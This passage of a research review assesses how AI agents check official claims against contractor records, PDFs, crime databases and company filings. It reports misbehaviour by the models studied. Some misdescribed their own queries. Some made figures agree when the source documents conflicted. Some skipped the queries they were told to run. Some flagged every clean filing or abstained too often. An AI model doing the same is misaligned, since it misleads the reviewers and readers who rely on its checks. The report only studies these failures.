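Gupta measured how often software misses such links without access to the parent field. The study used US contract data for fiscal 2025 to test seven common ways of shortlisting records that might belong together, including similar spelling, shared addresses and similarity of meaning. Among owners and subsidiaries with no distinctive word in common, the seven methods combined shortlisted only 6.8% of the true pairs. A better model at the next stage could not recover the other 93.2%, because those pairs would never reach it. Gupta did not test language models, which may have learned who owns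 a company during training or be able to look it up. An agent should search ownership records before it adds up contracts.

Ownership records contain errors too. The US government publishes the same contractor registrations through two channels, and Gupta found 248 contractors for which both channels listed a parent company separate from the contractor itself. For 46 of them (18.5%), the channels listed substantively different companies. Some of these differences reflect a change of owner between updates, and others are mistakes. The contract archive also listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities.

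The SEC lists are a useful independent check. Among companies whose names share no distinctive word, the lists confirmed 64% of the links Gupta could test, compared with 0.16% when Gupta paired subsidiaries with random parents. But companies can leave minor subsidiaries off the lists, so a missing name does not disprove ownership.

The opposite error is to merge two different people or companies, which could lead a checker to accuse the wrong one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers and fathers, but a rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

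Language models are good at this part of the task. Smith and colleagues tested them on pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registries and similar sources, most of which human analysts had judged. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rule-based program. Answering "same" every time would score 87%, and a third of the pairs were automatic matches that raised every system's score, so these results are less impressive than they look. The models' errors mostly involved names written in different alphabets and small discrepancies in dates or ID numbers.

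An index had already selected these pairs because they shared names, identifiers or other features, so the test leaves out links like the one between HEICO and Blue Aerospace. Judging two records side by side is close to solved, but an agent still has to think to look for the second record.

### Extracting text and tables

A PDF can contain text that software reads directly, or only a picture of a page, which software must convert to text using optical character recognition (OCR). Many of Diavgeia's PDFs contain text with broken encoding, which looks normal on the screen but can turn into the wrong characters when a program extracts it.

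Antoniou and colleagues compared several methods on 200 of these files. Direct extraction took less than a tenth of a second in total. Two OCR programs took about seven minutes each at their faster settings, and the language model GPT-5-nano took about seven hours. The researchers chose direct extraction for the full million documents, mainly for its speed. However, they describe it as unreliable on files with broken encoding, so some of the resulting text may be damaged.

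When a document's text is damaged, a search for a word plainly visible on the page returns no result and no warning. Before concluding that a document does not mention something, an agent can look for garbled characters and run OCR on the doubtful pages.

An extracted table can be wrong even when every character is correct. It may lose a heading such as "in thousands", or shift a column so that last year's figures appear under this year, and the numbers will still look plausible. Comparing the sum of the rows with the printed total will catch a missing row or a misread digit, but the figures still add up when a column has shifted or a heading is lost. The agent therefore also has to compare the headings with an image of the page, though neither check would detect a forged record.

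### Reading what was found

An agent with the right documents can still misread them. In one test on Diavgeia, Antoniou and colleagues used a language model to write 500 questions, each from a single decision. Their system's answers matched the expected ones 66.6% of the time. In a second test, people asked 20 questions about five public bodies, and most of the questions required combining several decisions. The system got 14 fully right, three partly right and three wrong.

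The system was weakest at totals. For a hospital in Athens, it found all three relevant decisions but reported a sum of €243,380.00, when the correct figure was €338,580.80. Newer models with a calculator should make fewer mistakes like this. Even the correct sum would not be the amount the hospital spent, because the three decisions commit money and do not record payments.

Two further studies gave models the documents and tested only how well they read them. RAND, a US policy research organisation, built a benchmark of claims about technical reports like its own. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, had models sort each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness. The categories distinguish, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from one the report does not support at all. The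 models were right 48% to 54% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

Choosing among six labels is harder than choosing among three, so these scores don't translate directly into error rates for "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough information". Abdurahaman and colleagues call their results preliminary, describe the systems as baseline configurations, and recommend trying newer reasoning models. The benchmark also covers only claims about single reports, but checking an official claim often requires several documents.

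Google's tests of three models from late 2025 also found many errors, even when the models were given the right document. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 62% and 70% on "grounding", which means basing an answer on a supplied document. They scored between 73% and 84% on questions they could research with web search. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap does not prove that reading is harder than searching.

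*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined the kinds of errors that models make when they read documents for journalists. It used 300 documents about the US government's attempts to ban TikTok, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. This is the size of a modest reporting project, far smaller than the collections behind systems such as the Epstein Files Engine. The study gave models 10, 100 or all 300 documents and asked five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases.

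| Tool | Tested in | Responses | With an unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 15 | 40% |
| NotebookLM | July 2025 | 15 | 13% |

ChatGPT has fewer responses because it accepted at most 100 documents. NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites a source passage for its statements, did best. But the ranking of the tools is uncertain, because 13% is two responses out of 15 and only one person judged the answers. The models behind the tools are also more than a year old.

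The types of error are more informative than the rates. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added unsupported claims about a document's purpose or audience, such as that a filing was meant for lawyers. They also dropped attributions, which turned a senator's opinion about TikTok into a statement of fact. A reader who checks only names and figures would miss both kinds of error.

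Dropping an attribution is especially harmful when an agent checks official claims, because the agent can end up using a claim as evidence for itself. Suppose a council report includes the sentence "the mayor stated that road repair spending rose 20%", and the agent notes only that road repair spending rose 20%. When the agent later compares the mayor's claim with its notes, it will wrongly conclude that an official document confirms the claim.

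## Checking claims against large databases

When a city attorney announces that crime fell last year, the primary record may be a register with one row for each offence. No single row confirms or contradicts the claim, and an agent can't read every row. It has to write a program that counts the offences, then judge whether the program counted the right thing.

### Why the agent needs queries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Theologitis and colleagues built ClaimDB to test agents on databases that average 4.6 million records in 11 tables. Written out as text, such a database is about 110 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models with the longest inputs accepted only one to two million. Devasier, Putta and colleagues, in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, created 78,503 test claims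 from tables of official OECD statistics that average more than 500,000 rows each.

The agent sends the database a query, usually in a language called SQL. The database filters, groups, adds or sorts the rows and returns a short result, often only a few numbers. Because the database does the arithmetic reliably, the main risk is that the agent translates the claim into the wrong query.

### From claim to verdict

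*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2026) describes a system of four cooperating agents that check claims this way. The researchers tested it on a claim by Seattle's City Attorney, Ann Davison, who wrote in her 2024 annual report that "2024 saw a reduction in property crime and violent crime in Seattle". They loaded the city's public dataset of about 1.5 million crimes recorded since 2008 into a database and gave Thucy the sentence without further guidance.

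1. **Claim.** Property crime and violent crime both fell between 2023 and 2024.
2. **Query.** Take every crime with an offence date in 2023 or 2024, keep those in the two categories, group them by year and category, and count the rows in each group.
3. **Result.** The database returned the four counts below.
4. **Comparison.** Both categories rose slightly, while the claim requires both to fall.
5. **Verdict.** Thucy returned "Inaccurate", which corresponds to "contradicted".

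| Category | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 40,951 | 41,220 | +0.7% |
| Violent crime | 5,435 | 5,477 | +0.8% |

Theologitis and Suciu ran the query themselves and found the same counts on the police department's public dashboard. This confirms that Thucy counted correctly, but its verdict is less certain. The increases are under 1%, and the query assigned crimes to years by the date of the offence. Using the date each crime was reported would move some crimes into a different year and could turn a small rise into a small fall. The city also updates the dataset almost daily, so the attorney's office may have seen lower counts for 2024 when it wrote its report. A checker should rule out both explanations before telling readers that the attorney was wrong.

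### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

A second Seattle claim shows how a query can work correctly and still produce the wrong verdict. In 2025 the news site MyNorthwest reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle fell 36% from summer 2024 to summer 2025. Thucy took "downtown" to mean three neighbourhoods, tried adding a fourth, found no drop close to 36%, and returned "Inaccurate".

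The definition was reasonable, but about half the values in the neighbourhood column were missing. A filter on that column drops every crime with no recorded neighbourhood, without warning. The researchers also wondered whether another definition of downtown would produce the 36% drop, so they selected crimes by distance from the central library instead.

| Distance from the library | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change |
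|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 km | 30 | 37 | +23% |
| Under 0.7 km | 112 | 87 | −22% |
| Under 1.0 km | 178 | 146 | −18% |
| Under 1.5 km | 302 | 289 | −4% |

The answer depended heavily on where downtown ended, which could not be determined from the database. The researchers eventually found the original statement, in which the Downtown Seattle Association said the 36% referred to the police department's "M sectors". The news report had replaced this with "downtown". Given the original wording, Thucy filtered by police sector, counted 105 violent crimes in the first summer and 67 in the second, and returned "Verified". An agent should therefore look for the original version of a claim before it writes a query, because press coverage can omit the detail that defines what a number covers.

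*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) studies failures of this kind, in which a query runs without error but its operations do not match what the user meant. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives further examples, such as grouping by the wrong column or leaving out an exclusion. An agent may also say that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. Reviewers therefore have to read the query as well as the explanation.

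People who write queries for a living make similar mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two popular collections of database questions, in which each question comes with a reference query that is supposed to give the right answer. The table shows some of the errors they found.

| The question asked for | The reference query |
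|---|---|
| Schools | Also counted school districts |
| Pupils in grades 1 to 12 | Included kindergarten |
| The budget of an event | Did not add up the event's several budget rows |
| The slowest lap time | Sorted times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes |
| Records up to an end date | Stopped at the start of that day and lost the rest of it |

In BIRD, one of the collections, 263 of the 498 examples examined (52.8%) had an error in the question, the query or the background information. More than half of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or of how the tables were organised. BIRD's creators had used independent annotators and expert review, so these errors are evidently hard to spot. For example, a query that counts districts as schools still returns a plausible number.

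*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) sorted agents' wrong answers by cause and attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to selecting the wrong data. One agent tried to extract a book's publication year with a text pattern that matched part of the ISBN.

A second agent can catch many of these errors by testing a query's assumptions. Jin and colleagues built one on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. It runs small queries to check, for example, whether a supposedly useless column separates schools from districts, then writes a report for a human expert. On BIRD, 83% of its flags were correct, and it found 42% more faulty examples than an earlier expert audit. One extra query counting the empty cells in the neighbourhood column would have exposed the problem with the downtown claim.

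### Hiding the claimed number

A model that is given the number in a claim may write that number into the query meant to check it. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) translates sentences from articles into SQL queries on the datasets the articles refer to. One newspaper sentence was about two fatal accidents at Malaysia Airlines. Given the full sentence, the model wrote a query that could only return 2. When the researchers replaced the number with "x", the model correctly looked up the airline's accidents.

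CEDAR saves money by trying cheap methods first. In the simplest method, a model writes one query from the masked sentence, the paragraph around it and the table's structure. If the result is far from the claimed number, CEDAR tries again or moves to a more expensive method, ending with agents that can explore the data. In one example, an agent searched for wine consumption in the "United States" and got nothing. It then listed the country names in the table, found "USA", and corrected the query.

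CEDAR's agent never sees the claimed number, but its query tool reports whether each result is close to the claimed number, too high or too low. Once CEDAR accepts a query, it rounds the result to the precision of the claim and compares the two. A result of 3.140 would support a claim of 3.1 but not a claim of 3.143.

Jayasekara and Trummer tested CEDAR with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Claims | Number | Recall | Precision | Cost |
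|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in news articles, survey summaries and Wikipedia | 392 | 90% | 60% | $18.12 |
| Numbers from Wikipedia tables | 100 | 85% | 88% | $1.46 |
| Names and other text in Wikipedia articles | 50 | 100% | 33% | $1.90 |

The first row is the closest to real fact-checking. CEDAR caught nine in ten of the wrong numbers for less than five cents a claim, but four in ten of its flags were false alarms. On the same claims, an older system, AggChecker, caught 71% of the wrong numbers, and 64% of its flags were false alarms. CEDAR's results are good enough to give an editor a list of figures to recheck before publication, but not to publish verdicts without review. The models are old, and newer ones should translate claims more accurately.

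CEDAR marks a claim as correct by default if it can't produce a working query. This keeps an editor's list of claims to review short, but it is risky for official claims because a government could pass the check by making claims that its published data do not cover. An agent checking official claims should return "not enough information" instead.

The other risk comes from using the claimed number to judge the query. CEDAR treats a numerical result as plausible if it has the same order of magnitude as the claim, because earlier research found that wrong numbers are usually close to the right ones. DOGE's $8 billion entry for the ICE contract was a thousand times too large. CEDAR would treat the correct result, $8 million, as a probable translation error and try another query. If the database still held the outdated 2022 entry, a later query could return $8 billion, and CEDAR would mark the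 claim as correct. To avoid this, an agent can settle on the query before comparing its result with the claim.

### The ClaimDB test

CEDAR's news articles came with fairly small datasets. ClaimDB tests the same skill on 80 large databases about subjects such as schools, crime, health care and finance. Theologitis and colleagues built it in five steps from BIRD, the collection that Jin and colleagues audited.

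1. They started with about 11,000 questions and their reference queries.
2. They kept questions that require combining a lot of data, for example by averaging, ranking or joining at least three tables. They also dropped any question whose answer ran to more than ten rows, which left about 6,500.
3. They ran each query and gave the question and the answer to GPT-5, which wrote claims that agreed with the answer and claims that conflicted with it.
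4. GPT-5 also wrote claims that the database could not settle. For these it saw a list of the database's tables and columns.
5. Three smaller models from other companies reviewed every claim, and a single objection was enough to remove it. This step eliminated about 14% of the claims.

The final set has 53,368 claims, of which 12,855 are supported, 16,529 are contradicted and 23,984 are labelled "not enough information". One question was which five California cities had the fewest pupils. GPT-5 used the answer to write a supported claim that named the right five cities and a contradicted claim that named others.

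The unsettled claims fall into three groups. Some concern facts the database does not store, such as whether most families in the town of Hyampom choose homeschooling. Others are opinions, such as which town has the most nurturing schools. The rest are hypothetical, such as how a new campus in 2020 would have changed a town's ranking.

Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,000 of the claims, divided equally among the three verdicts, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Each model could run any SQL query but could make at most 20 calls per claim, and exceeding the limit counted as a failure. Seventeen models scored below 55%. GPT-5-mini did best with 83%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 81% and Gemini 3 Flash with 80%.

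The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 34%, about the same as guessing. Some models often gave a verdict without running any queries, despite instructions to look at the database first. The best models typically averaged four to eight calls per claim, and models that made many more tended to do worse. Theologitis and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data that builds up in long sessions, since one careless query can return hundreds of thousands of values. But weaker models may also need more attempts because they make more mistakes.

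### Too few abstentions or too many

The models differed greatly in how they handled claims that the data could not settle, and overall accuracy does not show this. The table gives the share of each kind of claim that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 68% |
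| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 66% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 67% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 31% | 31% | 94% |
| Cogito 14B (open) | 14% | 18% | 97% |

When the three best models, all proprietary, answered "not enough information", they were right at least 96% of the time. But they gave a definite verdict on between 22% and 33% of the claims that the database could not settle, which in a real check would mean unfounded confirmations or accusations.

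Many of the open models, which anyone can download, had the opposite problem. Qwen3 8B recognised 94% of the unsettled claims, but only because it abstained so often. More than half of its abstentions were wrong, and it identified fewer than a third of the contradicted claims. An auditor using it would miss most false claims, even though the data to disprove them was available.

The division between proprietary and open models has exceptions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small proprietary model, performed much like the weaker open models, recognising 95% of the unsettled claims but only 12% of the contradicted ones. An auditor therefore has to test the particular model rather than infer its behaviour from who made it.

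ClaimDB's unsettled claims are also easier to recognise than many of those a checker would meet. A model can often identify an opinion or a hypothetical from its wording alone. Theologitis and colleagues made the test harder by choosing hypothetical claims and claims about missing facts that stayed close to the database's subject. But the set has no category for claims like the one about downtown Seattle, where the right column exists but half of it is empty. An agent checking such a claim gets a result that looks like an answer, which probably makes abstaining harder.

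### What the scores leave uncertain

GPT-5-mini's other weakness was contradicting claims that the test labelled as supported. Its published precision and recall imply that it contradicted between 22% and 25% of these claims. If nine in ten official claims were true, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the false claims it caught.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the test. If one of BIRD's reference queries gives the wrong answer, a claim that GPT-5 wrote to agree with that answer would probably be false, and an agent that computed the right answer would lose a point for contradicting it. The three reviewing models would not flag the error, because they were instructed to treat BIRD's answer as the truth. Claims written to conflict with a wrong answer would usually still be false, so the agent would still get those right. Such errors would therefore produce the pattern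 seen in the three best models, which did much better on contradicted claims than on supported ones. The pattern could also come from a real tendency to find fault, and the published scores cannot separate the two explanations.

Jin and colleagues tested how much such errors can matter by taking 100 BIRD questions, correcting the 48 that had problems, and retesting 16 systems that translate questions into SQL. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while four systems got worse. ClaimDB's test claims come from the same part of BIRD where Jin and colleagues found these errors. Other researchers had worked to clean up that part, so a cleaned version may contain fewer errors, and an error in a question or query does not always change the answer. The share of wrong labels in ClaimDB is therefore unknown.

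Other features make ClaimDB easier than checking a real official claim. GPT-5 wrote the claims from exact answers, so they tend to be clear about what they measure, while officials often leave the measure or the period unclear. Each agent also receives the one database it needs instead of having to find it. All the evidence is in tables, whereas company filings mix tables with text and footnotes.

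The choice of models, by contrast, probably makes the 83% too low for current agents, because larger and newer models should do better. All 30 models date from 2025 or earlier, most are small or inexpensive versions, and the open ones all have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Cost also limited the test, since running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 1,000 or so claims cost $43, or about four cents each. Thucy, which used the full GPT-5 for its lead agent, cost about 20 cents for a messy claim like the one about downtown Seattle. At that price, it is affordable to have an agent check a claim under several definitions and test each query for missing data.

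## Checking figures in company filings

Company accounts, unlike a crime register, contain many totals that their rows must add up to, and the same figure often appears in more than one statement. An agent can therefore find some errors in a filing without outside evidence. It needs to do this before it uses the filing to check what a chief executive said about profit or cash.

### Three statements and their links

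Large US companies publish three main statements in an annual filing called a 10-K. The *income statement* lists the year's revenue and costs and ends with net income, or profit. The *balance sheet* lists what the company owns (assets) and owes (liabilities) on the last day of the year, and the difference is the owners' share (equity). The *cash flow statement* shows how the company's cash changed during the year.

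Several equations, called accounting identities, tie the statements together:

- Assets = liabilities + equity.
- Net income on the income statement = net income on the cash flow statement.
- Cash at the start of the year + the year's change in cash = cash at the end of the year, which should match the cash on the balance sheet.
- The change in retained earnings (past profits that the company has kept) = net income − dividends, apart from adjustments such as share repurchases.

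The accounts of an invented company show how a link can break.

| Statement | Figures, $ million |
|---|---|
| Income statement | Revenue 500 − costs 440 = net income 60 |
| Cash flow statement | Opening cash 80 + change 20 = closing cash 100 |
| Balance sheet, assets | Cash 95 + other assets 505 = 600 |
| Balance sheet, claims on the assets | Liabilities 350 + equity 250 = 600 |

Each statement adds up, and the balance sheet balances. But the cash flow statement ends with $100 million in cash, while the balance sheet lists $95 million. Unless the two statements define cash differently, at least one of the figures is wrong, though comparing them does not show which.

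US companies file their financial statements in XBRL, a format in which every number has machine-readable tags for its accounting concept, period and unit. Each filing also lists which items add up to which totals, so software can check the sums.

### Errors planted in real accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether language models can find inconsistent figures in company accounts. Panda took the accounts of 43 large US companies from XBRL data and changed one figure at a time, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes meant that a statement no longer added up, while others made it inconsistent with another statement or with the previous year's figures.

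The models received 105 sets of accounts, of which 43 were clean and 62 contained an error. Panda had dropped three other sets because the changed figure was not among those shown to the models. The prompt contained a checklist of sums and links to verify, with instructions to ignore small rounding differences and say whether the accounts contained an error. Fourteen models completed the test.

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate |
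|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. The seven in the last row flagged everything, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can detect errors. Their precision of 59% is the share of test cases that contained an error.

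Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, although 43 clean cases are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent. Two newer models from the same company flagged every case. Panda did not control the models' reasoning settings, so the change of model may not be the only cause of the difference. Either way, an auditor who upgrades to a newer model has to repeat the tests.

Part of Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score came from a flaw in the planted errors. Companies usually report in whole millions or thousands, but a 0.5% change turned $532 million into $534.66 million, and the model sometimes cited the odd decimals as the reason it was suspicious. When Panda rounded the planted figures as in real filings, the model's recall fell to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, still with no false alarms. Rounding also cut Qwen's recall from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. The 79% is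 the better estimate of Claude Sonnet 4's ability, and at that level the model would be useful for a first screening but not for declaring a filing free of errors.

### The items that were not shown

To find out why models flagged clean accounts, Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had correctly calculated a real difference between two numbers, but the difference was harmless. For example, Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory came to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the test's shortened balance sheet left out.

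The checklist may have caused some of these false alarms. One of its questions was "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR is accounts receivable, or unpaid customer bills. Most large companies have other current assets too, so a model that followed the checklist literally would find an "error" in almost any set of accounts.

Panda wrote an alternative prompt that tells the model not to assume the visible items are complete, but did not test it, so the size of the checklist's effect is unknown. The checklist can't fully explain the false alarms, because Claude Sonnet 4 used the same one and raised none. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set of accounts when its prompt had no checklist.

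The answer format was another problem, because the models could only say whether the accounts contained an error. The right verdict on Cisco's subtotal was "not enough information". GPT-4.1 came close to this kind of answer once, when it described Berkshire Hathaway's accounts as consistent "within the level of detail given". Adding a third option would not be enough, since many models in the ClaimDB test used it far too often or too rarely.

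### Fixed rules compared with models

Panda also wrote a program that checks the accounts with fixed rules and no language model, and ran it on a larger set of 1,942 planted errors.

| Program | Errors caught | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rules | 53% | 0% |
| 30 rules | 100% | 100% |

The 15 rules caught every broken link between statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, the size of the error made almost no difference, because the program caught a change of 0.5% as easily as one of 20% when a rule covered the altered figure and missed both otherwise.

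Some of the 30 rules were sums that left out components. One rule equated spending on buildings and equipment with all the cash a company used for investing, although companies also invest by buying other businesses and securities. The two figures could differ by more than 1,000% even in clean accounts.

The longer program made the same mistake as GPT-4.1, so the mistake is not peculiar to language models. A calculator would not prevent it either, because the arithmetic was already correct. A checker can use a sum to find an error only if it knows that the list of parts is complete. An agent with access to the full filing can look for missing items before it decides, but the models in this test could not.

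The shorter program raised no false alarms on clean accounts, but Panda had built the accounts to satisfy those 15 rules. Where a company did not report its total liabilities, for instance, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, so the balance sheet was certain to balance. Panda also discarded companies whose source data contained inconsistencies. The same rules would probably raise some false alarms on filings that had not been prepared this way.

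Human reviewers tend to flag too few errors, unlike the models that flagged everything. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. One kind of error resembles a false official claim, such as a report whose text gives growth as 10.9% when its own table shows 5.7%. The table below covers the errors that required this kind of reasoning.

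| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |

The people missed more than half of the errors but were usually right when they flagged something. GPT-4o found more errors, but only about one in every three or four of its flags was correct. A flag counted as correct only if the model quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error.

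Models are also better at applying one rule than at finding every violation at once. Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 accounting rules for *FinRule-Bench* and planted violations of them in statements from real 10-K filings. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o judged compliance with a single rule correctly 74% of the time. When a statement could break several rules, the model was right 80% of the time about whether anything was wrong, but it listed exactly the right violations only 34% of the time. The models in this study are old, but running the rules one by one takes little compute and leaves a record of which ones the agent checked.

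### Comparing statements with transactions

Accounting identities can be used to check a company's figures against each other. An auditor also checks the figures against the underlying transactions, as GPT-4 did in the test by Wang and colleagues. Each stage of the audits was scored separately, so the scores show where the audits failed.

| Stage | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
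| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the faulty row | 74% | 59% |
| Cite the right accounting standard as first choice | 26% | 19% |
| Complete every stage | 4% | 3% |

Citing the standard was the hardest scored step. The overall scoring was also strict, since the corrected table had to match the reference almost word for word.

GPT-4 raised no false alarms on correct statements, whereas the later GPT-4.1 flagged nearly all of them in Panda's test. GPT-4 probably did better because the invented transactions in its test accounted for every row, so no items were missing. They also made errors easy to notice. In the example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, a single bond issue equals all of Meta's long-term debt. A real company's ledger is far larger, and an auditor often sees only a sample of it.

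Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, started one step earlier, with invented invoices, bank statements and contracts. Each model had to turn these documents into ledger entries, compile the entries into a balance sheet, and report any contradiction between the documents. GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of the cases without contradictions.

DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right in 7% of these cases. When a program added up the model's entries instead, 47% were right. The model had found most of the amounts but failed to combine them correctly, which is a strong reason to leave the adding to software.

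Using software as a reviewer, however, made two models worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. The researchers told three models where their balance sheets differed from their own entries and let them revise their answers once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But on the cases with contradictory documents, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correctly identifying the contradiction fell by 52 points and Qwen 3 235B's by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which could be due to chance.

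The feedback showed the models a difference between the figures, and they tended to make the figures agree instead of reporting that the documents conflicted. An auditor's job is to report such conflicts, so an agent should look for contradictions in the documents and record them before it tries to balance the figures.

### Real errors in XBRL filings

All of these tests used planted errors or invented documents, whereas *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used errors that companies had made in their filings. The Data Quality Committee publishes automated rules for checking XBRL filings, along with the errors they detect. The researchers built 1,102 tasks of three types from the committee's messages about filings between 2020 and 2024, and gave them to 13 models.

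| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the items with the wrong accounting tag | DeepSeek-V3 | 12% |
| Classify a faulty relationship between two items | GPT-4o | 92% |
| State a reported figure and calculate what it should have been | Fino1-14B | 14% |

The first score is the share of cases in which the model found at least one of the wrong tags among its first 20 answers. The second task was much easier because the model was given the two items and only had to choose among three labels.

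The third task comes closest to checking a number, and 14% is a very low score. Most models struggled mainly with the calculation rather than with finding the reported figure. But the test gave them little chance to calculate properly. They received about 36,000 tokens of XBRL code on average, had no calculator, and had to reply with two numbers and no explanation in at most 512 tokens.

The best model, Fino1-14B, failed mainly because it did not give its answer in the required format, which happened in 71% of cases. It made a calculation error in only 9%. The 14% result therefore shows that reading raw XBRL and doing the sums unaided is a bad method, but it is poor evidence about agents that can use tools.

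### Leaving the calculation to tools

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, gave the third task to agents with tools. In their system, AuditFlow, the agents decide what to look at, but fixed programs do the calculations.

1. Software turns the filing and the official US list of accounting concepts into a map of which items add up to which totals.
2. Two agents search the map. One starts from the accounting rules and the other from the reported figures.
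3. The agents call fixed programs to test the figures. If a filing reports assets of 100 but the parts are 60 and 45, the program returns 105 and a violation.
4. If the agents disagree, a third agent sends them back to investigate further. A formula then combines their reports into a verdict.

The researchers collected 1,000 known violations from 548 filings. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the reported figure and the right one. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, except for the last row, which used no model.

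| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The method from FinAuditing | 7.8% |
| One agent with AuditFlow's tools | 68.6% |
| AuditFlow | 87.7% |
| The fixed programs alone | 86.7% |

Separating search from calculation helped. On a sample of 300 cases, removing the fixed checks cut the score from 89% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 83% to 23% with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

The agents added little to what the programs achieved alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AuditFlow corrected 11 of the programs' 1,000 answers and made one correct answer wrong. The net gain was three answers with GPT-4o and zero with a large Qwen model. With the other three models, AuditFlow did worse than the programs alone.

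A team of agents may not be necessary either. The single agent in the table started from the reported figures, but one that started from the rules scored 88.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the 300-case sample, against 88.7% for the full team. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team led by about five points.

Agents were more useful where the programs missed violations. One check looks for negative values in items that should be positive. A narrow version skipped many items that can be negative for good reasons, such as a company's accumulated losses. With this version, letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 report violations that the programs had missed raised its score from 70% to 84%. Doing the same with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, lowered its score from 68% to 60%.

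Widening the check to include those items raised the programs' own score on the 1,000 cases from 59% to 87%. But every case contained a violation, so flagging more negative values could not lower the score. The researchers acknowledge that the wider check may be less precise and that the test doesn't cover filings without errors. Panda's 30 rules were useless despite having perfect recall. AuditFlow's results show that software can usually work out the right figure once someone knows there is an error, but they don't show that it can tell faulty filings from clean ones.

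AuditFlow avoids the mistake that GPT-4.1 made with Cisco because its program for checking totals skips a sum if any of the parts is missing. However, it then returns "ok", the same result as when a sum is correct. An auditor cannot tell whether the figures matched or the program never compared them, so a checking tool should return "not checked" as a separate result.

Recent coding agents can do much of this work with programs they write themselves. The researchers gave 100 structurally complex cases to four of them, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The agents received the filing and a description of the rules, and scored between 76% and 85%. Access to AuditFlow's tools added 8 to 12 points. With or without those tools, the agents solved none of the seven cases that required adding up a breakdown of a total, such as revenue by region. The scores are not directly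 comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that the 14% in FinAuditing is a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

### Consistent and still false

A filing can satisfy every accounting identity and still be false. Suppose the invented company corrects the cash on its balance sheet to $100 million and other assets to $500 million. It then records a fictitious $10 million sale on credit. Ignoring tax, the accounts change as follows.

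| $ million | True accounts | With the false sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 510 |
| Net income | 60 | 70 |
| Closing cash | 100 | 100 |
| Total assets | 600 | 610 |
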